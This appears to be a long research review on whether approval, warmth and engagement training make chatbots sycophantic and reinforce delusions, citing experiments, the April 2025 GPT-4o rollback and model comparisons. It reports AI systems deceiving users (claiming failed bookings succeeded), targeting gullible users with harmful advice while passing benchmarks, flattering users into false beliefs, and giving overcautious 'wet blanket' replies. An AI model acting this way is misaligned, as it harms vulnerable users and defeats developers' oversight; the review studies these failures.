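According to Shapira's theorem, preference optimization makes a model more sycophantic only if the reward favours agreement. To find out whether real rewards favour agreement, researchers have analysed raters' choices, trained models on approval, and measured sycophancy at each stage of training. Most of these experiments concern ordinary mistakes and opinions, so they provide only indirect evidence about delusions.

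### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. From these features, a statistical model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

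The same researchers then optimized replies against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured whether a chatbot praised an argument more when the user liked it, changed a factual answer to suit the user's guess, or repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Picking the reply that the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made the factual and poetry errors less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the poetry errors and the biased praise became more common. The reward model's effect on the poetry errors therefore depended on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimization.

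The paper's clearest evidence against the reward model comes from 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. This suggests that raters may be more likely to miss elaborate technical delusions than crude ones.

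Raters who prefer an agreeable reply may be rewarding a correct answer, since users are sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated users' valid claims from invalid or doubtful ones in three sets of human ratings. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

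The results are worse for some false beliefs. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, while the Anthropic crowdworkers were playing the part of users, so the difference between those two datasets fits Shapira's conjecture that people reward sycophancy more when they judge replies to their own prompts. However, the datasets also differ in topics and instructions. Raters also leaned more towards validation when the user seemed closed to disagreement, as people with delusions often are.

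### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers marked the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst as thumbs-down, and trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that needs examples labeled good or bad but not side-by-side comparisons. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

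Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging simulated therapy clients to take drugs, steal or commit violence. In another setting, it told users that it had booked their flights when the booking had failed. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. The researchers had built simulated users who rewarded such replies, which makes the results less surprising. The new finding is that ordinary safety training didn't stop the model from learning to give them.

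In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some clients were gullible. Their descriptions hinted that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced. These clients approved of replies that encouraged what they wanted to do, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when 2% of clients were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It also did so when the descriptions didn't state that these clients were gullible, presumably by detecting other differences.

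A company comparing average approval scores would miss this, and might even see a small improvement. Suppose sound advice satisfies 60% of ordinary users but only 20% of gullible ones, and encouragement would satisfy 90% of gullible ones. If gullible users make up 2% of the total, average approval is 59.2% when everyone gets sound advice and 60.6% when the chatbot encourages only the gullible users. Reading transcripts at random would not work much better, since a sample of 100 users would contain two gullible ones on average and none about 13% of the time.

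Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of clients were gullible, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the original and trained models on these tests, probably because the questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies. A paid rater would be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply, whereas a user's messages can reveal what they want to hear.

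The researchers tried two safeguards. They mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved the benchmark scores, which would have made a harmful model look safer. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

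The filter's failure in the therapy setting is more relevant to delusions. The filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful advice consistently from the borderline ones that remained. Harmful behavior learned in one setting also carried over to others. The claim that training on approval causes chatbots to reinforce delusions assumes a similar progression, from mild flattery to endorsing a delusion. These results make that progression more plausible, though none of the simulated users was delusional and no conversation had more than two exchanges. The experiments also can't measure how often real people reward harmful replies.

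*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used approval from real people. Users of Meta's chatbot could put a heart on a reply, and Meta chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the product. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3, than with a weight of 0.

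The models' tone became more positive and "bubbly", and overoptimized versions learned to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, perhaps partly because training had added a third goal. The reward model also tended to give valid refusals low scores, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. People probably don't often put a heart on a reply that corrects their delusion either.

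Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart, and hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A small and unusual part of the chatbot's use therefore shaped how it responded to everyone. The study is the best experimental evidence that a modest weight on real users' approval changes a large commercial chatbot. (OpenAI had also added a reward based on thumbs-up clicks before its April 2025 update.) But Han and colleagues compared the three versions on hearts, helpfulness and safety, and a drop in a general safety score doesn't show whether a model has become more willing to endorse false beliefs.

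### Training for warmth

A company can also make a chatbot friendlier without training it on approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. They told it to keep every fact unchanged while adding reassurance, caring language and validation of the user's feelings, according to the instructions in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the new replies. One was a version of GPT-4o, the model that Brooks almost certainly used.

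The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates on these tests ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user combined a false belief with an emotion.

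Other tests suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. They also refused openly harmful requests at similar rates. So a company could train a warmer model, run the usual checks, and not notice that the model had become worse at correcting sad users.

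Training a model to be warm can therefore make it more sycophantic even if the company collects no ratings. The effect may still depend on earlier approval training, however. All five models had already been through their developers' usual training, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may have taught such models to put kindness before correctness. Alternatively, models may have learned to associate the two from ordinary human writing, in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. Repeating the experiment on a model with no preference training would help to separate these explanations. Approval training can also increase warmth, as Meta's models became more effusive when trained to earn hearts.

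An AI judge can also reward warmth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that followed rules favouring the value, and another with rules favouring its opposite. Across the 20 values, the models rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for its opposite.

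That 3-point difference is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Still, the gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. For supportiveness, it reached 6 points.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The most serious evidence against blaming training on approval for sycophancy is that some models were sycophantic before they had any preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinion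 on politics or philosophy, and flattered the user when giving personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example replies | After preference optimization | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
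| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters when giving advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The large jumps in flattery came earlier, by the time the models had learned to imitate example replies. One of the largest later increases came after preference optimization, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This kind of training usually rewards answers that software can check. For these models, the popular account that human ratings turn an honest assistant into a flatterer is wrong,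 or at least badly incomplete.

To find the source of the sycophancy, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity associated with it and measured how strongly the training data activated that direction. The example replies scored about as high as the preference data and were 7 to 43 times more numerous. In each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all consisted of example replies. These datasets tended to be about people and full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", which fits the findings on warmth, though the measure may also partly track cheerfulness.

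None of this clears approval training, for several reasons:

- Other AI models wrote many of the example replies, and those models had been through preference training themselves. A small model could inherit sycophancy from ratings given to a larger one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.
- The preferred replies activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones in all three models, so the comparisons did push towards sycophancy, even if the effect on behaviour was inconsistent.
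- Percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose only from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference optimization, but the odds of agreement doubled.
- The three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons. The results therefore say little about a large commercial model that a company keeps updating on its own users' clicks.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference optimization can pass on sycophancy through data that looks neutral, so auditing the ratings may not be enough to rule it out either.

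### Delusions as fiction

Experiments on ordinary sycophancy may also miss the mechanism behind delusional conversations if a model endorses a delusion mainly because it is continuing a story. Researchers may not be able to tell from the model's written reasoning whether it is doing this. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to give harmful advice nearly always justified it in their reasoning as good for the user.

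*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a related explanation, that training makes the assistant role fairly safe and problems start when the model leaves it. In the simplest version of the approval account, by contrast, the assistant role is itself the problem, because training has made the assistant eager to please. The paper measured how closely a model's internal activity matched its usual role as an assistant. In one conversation, a user kept insisting that the model Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but drifted away from the assistant role as the user pushed back. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told them that they weren't losing touch with reality.

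The two explanations can be combined. The same paper describes Qwen's replies as sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs, and a model trained to please might be easier to pull out of its role. Telling their effects apart would require a model that was never trained on approval.

### The experiment that nobody has published

Researchers could isolate the effect of training on approval by training copies of the same base model that differ only in their approval signal, then testing each one on delusional conversations. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though some papers assume its result. *AI Psychosis* (2026), for example, found that delusion-related language increased over long conversations with chatbots and suggested that RLHF may sustain the pattern, but it did not vary the models' training.

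A good experiment would start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on replies written by people, so that it couldn't inherit sycophancy from another chatbot. One copy would get no approval signal, another would learn from independent raters, and several would learn from users' clicks, with the clicks weighted differently for each. Another copy, trained only for warmth, would show whether a warm style is enough to make a model reinforce delusions. The researchers would need to repeat each training run, since small differences between copies can arise by chance. They would also need to include users with surprising but true beliefs, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would look safe.

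*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) already provides test conversations for the experiment, with 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. It uses them in replay tests that score 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, but it tests only finished models, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training on approval. Most of the excerpts also include earlier replies that endorse the delusion, so the experiment would need new conversations too, to show whether a model starts a delusional spiral or only continues one.

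Meta could run a smaller version of this experiment with the three models that Han and colleagues trained, if it still has them. The models differ only in the weight given to hearts, so testing all three on the same delusional conversations would show whether giving more weight to real users' approval leads to more reinforcement of delusions. The test would not show where the original Llama model's sycophancy came from.

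## Before and after: the April 2025 GPT-4o update and later versions

In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, released the result to its users, and withdrew it within days, accidentally running a rough version of the missing experiment. It has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, and outside researchers have compared some of them. These comparisons involve real products, and some measure delusion reinforcement directly, which most of the training experiments do not. But in every case, several things changed at once.

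### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's account of May 2, 2025, the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier.

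The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened and did not include delusions in its list.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI usually tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in one model. For this update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which had probably amplified the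 shift towards sycophancy.

That assessment contains two explanations. The new signals may have rewarded agreement, or they may have diluted the primary signal by reducing its share of the total, which even signals neutral about flattery would do. Take the earlier example of a base model that agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, with $\beta=1$, and suppose that the primary signal subtracts two reward units from every agreeing reply. Training then cuts agreement to about 5%. If new, neutral signals halve the weight of the primary one, agreement is about 14%. If the new signals also add half a unit for agreement, it is about 21%. With these invented numbers, dilution accounts for slightly more than half of the increase, and any new signal of the same weight would have had that effect. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so its account supports the case against approval training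 less directly than it first appears to.

OpenAI may also have trained its models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before April. Its first account describes these ratings as a routine part of teaching its models, whereas its second describes a reward signal that the update introduced. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of the ratings, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in a weaker or less direct way. In that case, the rollback restored a model with less approval training, and nobody outside the company has seen a version of GPT-4o without any such training.

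OpenAI said that user memory "contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy" in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no data for either statement, and the lack of evidence may mean little because OpenAI had no routine test for sycophancy. Subscribers had the chat-history feature from April 10 and kept it after the rollback, so the feature alone can't explain why ChatGPT became conspicuously more sycophantic on April 25 and then improved. It could still have made sycophancy worse for some people, as OpenAI says it did. Experiments that switch memory on and off are a better way to settle this.

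### How the update passed review

OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and in the A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. These tests could miss a chatbot that flatters a user into a false belief, because that user isn't malicious and may never mention suicide or health.

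Some of the expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they talked about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the model. It later called this "the wrong call". (Journalists have also reported on an internal debate over the release, which bears mainly on engagement metrics.)

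The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. One of its measures was thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just trained the new model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter users to earn those clicks would therefore do well on the test. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, such as the gullible clients in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good, and to try some models on volunteers first. It did not promise to stop using clicks as a reward.

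### What the episode can establish

The episode's one strength as evidence about sycophancy is that OpenAI introduced the change on April 25 and reversed it on April 29, for largely the same people using the same product. Something in the update made the model more sycophantic. Users' personalities and vulnerabilities did not change and then revert in four days, so they can't explain the shift. Nor can GPT-4o's training on a lot of fiction alone, since the previous version was trained on it too.

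Because OpenAI bundled the changes, no one outside the company can say what made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI could probably find out. It had tested the changes separately before combining them, so it presumably had models with only one change each. Testing those models for sycophancy, along with a copy of the full update without the click-based reward, would show how much that reward contributed.

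The episode is much weaker evidence about delusions. The public had the updated model for four or five days, and by early May journalists were already describing people whose delusions had begun well before the update. Allan Brooks first asked about pi about a week after the rollback, and his belief developed over three weeks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in October 2025 and found that it still reinforced delusions heavily. The April update may have made some cases worse, but GPT-4o could draw people into a delusional spiral without it.

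News coverage is a poor guide to the number of cases in a given month. Kirgis and colleagues describe reports about heavy personal use of chatbots going from few to many in the summer of 2025. Journalists usually hear about such cases weeks or months after they begin, and they look harder for them once the subject is in the news. The Times published Brooks's story in August, though he had broken off his conversation in May.

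OpenAI was also investigating its own mistake with data that nobody else had. It had little reason to invent the embarrassing parts of its account, such as the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. Its diagnosis of the cause deserves less confidence. OpenAI published it four days after the rollback began, included no measurements, and blamed a technical interaction between reward signals, which is easier for a company to admit than commercial pressure.

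### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same conversations

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o by starting conversations with the same 14 messages. Five of these suggested mania or psychosis. In one, the user had slept two hours and said that elevators were stopping at whichever floor they thought of. Five others concerned conspiracies about subjects such as vaccines and weather control, and the remaining four were more open-ended. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. The researchers instructed it to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to steer the conversation there itself.

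The researchers held each conversation twice with each model, for 56 conversations in all. They used the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied in the messages by hand, and the application programming interface (API), which software developers use to connect to a model directly. On the website they used temporary chats so one conversation could not affect another.

Two research assistants graded every reply, giving each instance of a behaviour 1 to 3 points for its strength. A reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average number of points per reply.

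| Behaviour | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalation | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All protective behaviours | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Pushback | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

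On the website, GPT-5 scored about 70% lower than GPT-4o for delusion reinforcement. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 14 conversations per condition, because the gap is about 2.5 points and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 1.5. The difference in pushback, between 0.31 and 0.44, could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that GPT-5 was any better at contesting users' delusions.

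GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved similarly for the first few turns and differed most in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal denial to go with it. GPT-5 also had odd failures. It persuaded one simulated user to call a crisis line, then kept chatting approvingly as the user described the ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital.

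The subject of the conversation mattered too. GPT-4o scored higher for harmful than for protective behaviour in all five conspiracy conversations, but in only two of the five about mania or psychosis. It may have detected an obvious crisis more readily than a false theory. GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o in open-ended intellectual exploration than it did in other conversations. Very few conversations were of this kind, but Brooks's began as one, so the improvement may be smallest in the kind of conversation that started his spiral.

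The grades are noisy. The two assistants' scores correlated at only 0.37 for delusion reinforcement and 0.21 for sycophancy. The main results held whichever assistant did the grading, and also when GPT-5 did it, though GPT-5 is not an independent judge of its own replies. The simulated user was willing to be led, so the scores don't show how often either model would reinforce delusions with ordinary users.

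### The same model name, different behaviour

OpenAI offers API versions that are meant to match the models in ChatGPT, but the API version of GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for delusion reinforcement as the website version and almost never suggested outside help. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT adds instructions, filters or other safeguards that the API lacks, or whether OpenAI runs slightly different models in the two places. The difference faded as the conversations went on and had disappeared after the fifteenth turn. If extra safeguards in ChatGPT explain the early difference, they had stopped working within 20 turns.

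Most researchers test chatbots through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. In this study, relying on the API would have exaggerated OpenAI's progress. Delusion reinforcement fell by about 85% between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the API, but by 70% on the website that people actually use.

The GPT-5 API version also changed drastically within two months. In mid-August, Sam Paech, who co-wrote the paper, sent it the same 14 messages for his own test, Spiral-Bench, and it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In early October, it showed clearly more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's API results stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a change in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to be the cause.

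The probable explanation is OpenAI's October 3 update to GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues tested an API version that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists several times in 2026 when the company redirected similar pointers to newer models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update, which was meant to improve how the model recognizes and responds to distress. In OpenAI's tests on conversations in which a user showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that complied with the company's policies rose from 27.3% with the old version to 92.6% with the new one.

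That rise overstates the improvement in everyday use. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was almost certain to score low. Outside experts found a smaller difference, though they compared different models. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies about mental health and found 39–52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

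### Penalizing sycophancy

The August version's poor results are surprising because OpenAI had already trained it to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. This method closely resembles the penalty Shapira and colleagues proposed.

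The sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke it fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. GPT-5's slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

These are OpenAI's own measurements of something it had trained the model to do, and a model can learn to score well without improving in the way its developers intended. But Kirgis and colleagues, who used different conversations and human graders, also found about half as much sycophancy in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o. At least part of the improvement therefore carries over beyond OpenAI's tests.

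OpenAI's results also suggest that making a model less sycophantic isn't enough to stop it from reinforcing delusions. When the company launched GPT-5, it had no established benchmark for emotional dependency or mental distress. It built one later, and GPT-5 did badly on it until the October update. The improvement fits one of the rival explanations, that models reinforce delusions partly because they fail to detect that something is wrong. A model could praise users sparingly and still handle a manic plan as an ordinary planning request. However, OpenAI hasn't described the October training in enough detail to show that better detection caused the improvement.

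### Which choice made the difference

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that AI companies' decisions influence these behaviours, since OpenAI's models improved after public criticism and lawsuits. This much seems right. OpenAI greatly reduced delusion reinforcement within a year, so it is not a fixed consequence of training a language model on human writing and letting people talk to it.

The improvement is much weaker evidence about the four suspected causes. Between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 of October 2025, OpenAI trained a new model, penalized sycophancy, introduced a new safety training method, and worked with clinicians on signs of distress. It also added a router, a program that sends each conversation to a faster or a more careful model. Any of these changes could have reduced delusion reinforcement. OpenAI did not report removing approval from its training, and it said it trained the router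 partly on which responses users preferred.

A remedy can also work without reversing the cause. If click-based rewards did make GPT-4o agree with deluded users, safety training could still suppress the behaviour in GPT-5 while those rewards continued to encourage it. Similarly, if a sycophancy penalty works, that doesn't show that approval training created the sycophancy, since the penalty would also work on sycophancy learned from example replies. Replay tests hold more constant than comparisons in which each model shapes its own conversation, but they have the same difficulty identifying causes within training.

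The researchers excluded memory from the website conversations. GPT-4o still reinforced delusions within 20 turns, so it needed neither memory nor an extremely long conversation to do so. The study didn't test whether memory would have made the problem worse, though Kirgis and colleagues suspect it would.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many users complained that the new model was cold and had forgotten their rapport. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, published in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the old model's warmth and conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. If that means 0.1%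 of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025, it is about 800,000 people. GPT-4o remained available through the API (OpenAI, 2026).

Even a sharp fall in delusional conversations after that date would be hard to interpret. The people still using GPT-4o had chosen it over newer models, often because they were attached to it, so they probably differed from other users in ways that affect their risk.

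The restoration of GPT-4o shows that users' approval can also shape a chatbot through managers' decisions, without a reward signal. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers directly influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This carries some risk, because training models to be warmer made them more likely to endorse false beliefs in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. But a friendlier style need not undo the progress on safety. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on OpenAI's internal tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

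### The newest models

Developers have continued to report progress in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the company's safety evaluations. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests and graders change, so these results can't be compared with the figures for GPT-4o.

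Some of OpenAI's tests now resemble delusional conversations in that the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole, though they are about self-harm and violence. GPT-6 Astra made significant gains on these tests. OpenAI also ran them with a safeguard that, like memory, carries information from one chat to the next, but uses it to detect danger by combining warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

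Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, measures the problem more directly. It includes a score for "encouragement of user delusion", meaning extreme sycophancy that involves a broader disconnection from reality. Other Claude models ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with the new model and judged its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors, but Anthropic describes it as broadly similar to recent models in encouraging delusions and on most other measures of misleading users. The scores average over every session, including many where delusions could hardly arise, so they are useful mainly for comparing one Claude model with another.

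Reducing sycophancy may make chatbots too negative. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and on warmth. Such replies could harm a person with an unusual but correct idea, and a person with a delusion might switch to a friendlier chatbot, as some GPT-4o users wanted to. Anthropic lists very long interactions among its audit's blind spots, so its scores provide little assurance about a conversation as long as Brooks's.

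## Engagement metrics: company documents, reporting and lawsuits

OpenAI released the April 2025 update because users in an A/B test seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was off. Critics often say the company "optimized for engagement", but they mean three different things by it. Engineers can train a model directly on a measure of use, such as how long people keep chatting. Managers can compare finished versions and release the one that brings the most people back. And a company under pressure to grow can neglect safety, whatever its metrics show.

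Only a description of the reward signals can show that a company trained a model directly on engagement metrics. To show that metrics decided a release, one needs the test results and an account of how managers used them. Blaming the need for growth requires evidence that people at the company knew about a risk and set it aside for commercial reasons. Much of the public evidence comes from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The reporters describe training on replies that users liked, followed by a choice between finished versions. The Decoder instead wrote in its summary that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT to boost interaction rates.

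### Training on engagement

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, has openly described using engagement as a reward. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained small reward models on records of what users did after each reply. One predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and a third predicted both.

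The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. This is the best-of-$N$ selection that Shapira and colleagues used to study sycophancy. Chai trained the reward models on engagement and left the chatbot unchanged, though the company planned to fine-tune it later. The table compares each reward model with no reward model in a 30-day A/B test on new users.

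| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The measured retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The reward that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a company can pursue return visits without keeping people in the app for as long as possible. A reward model that predicted top ratings from users lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted whether a reply would avoid the lowest rating lengthened them by 8.7%. Evidence about training on user approval therefore can't replace evidence about training on engagement.

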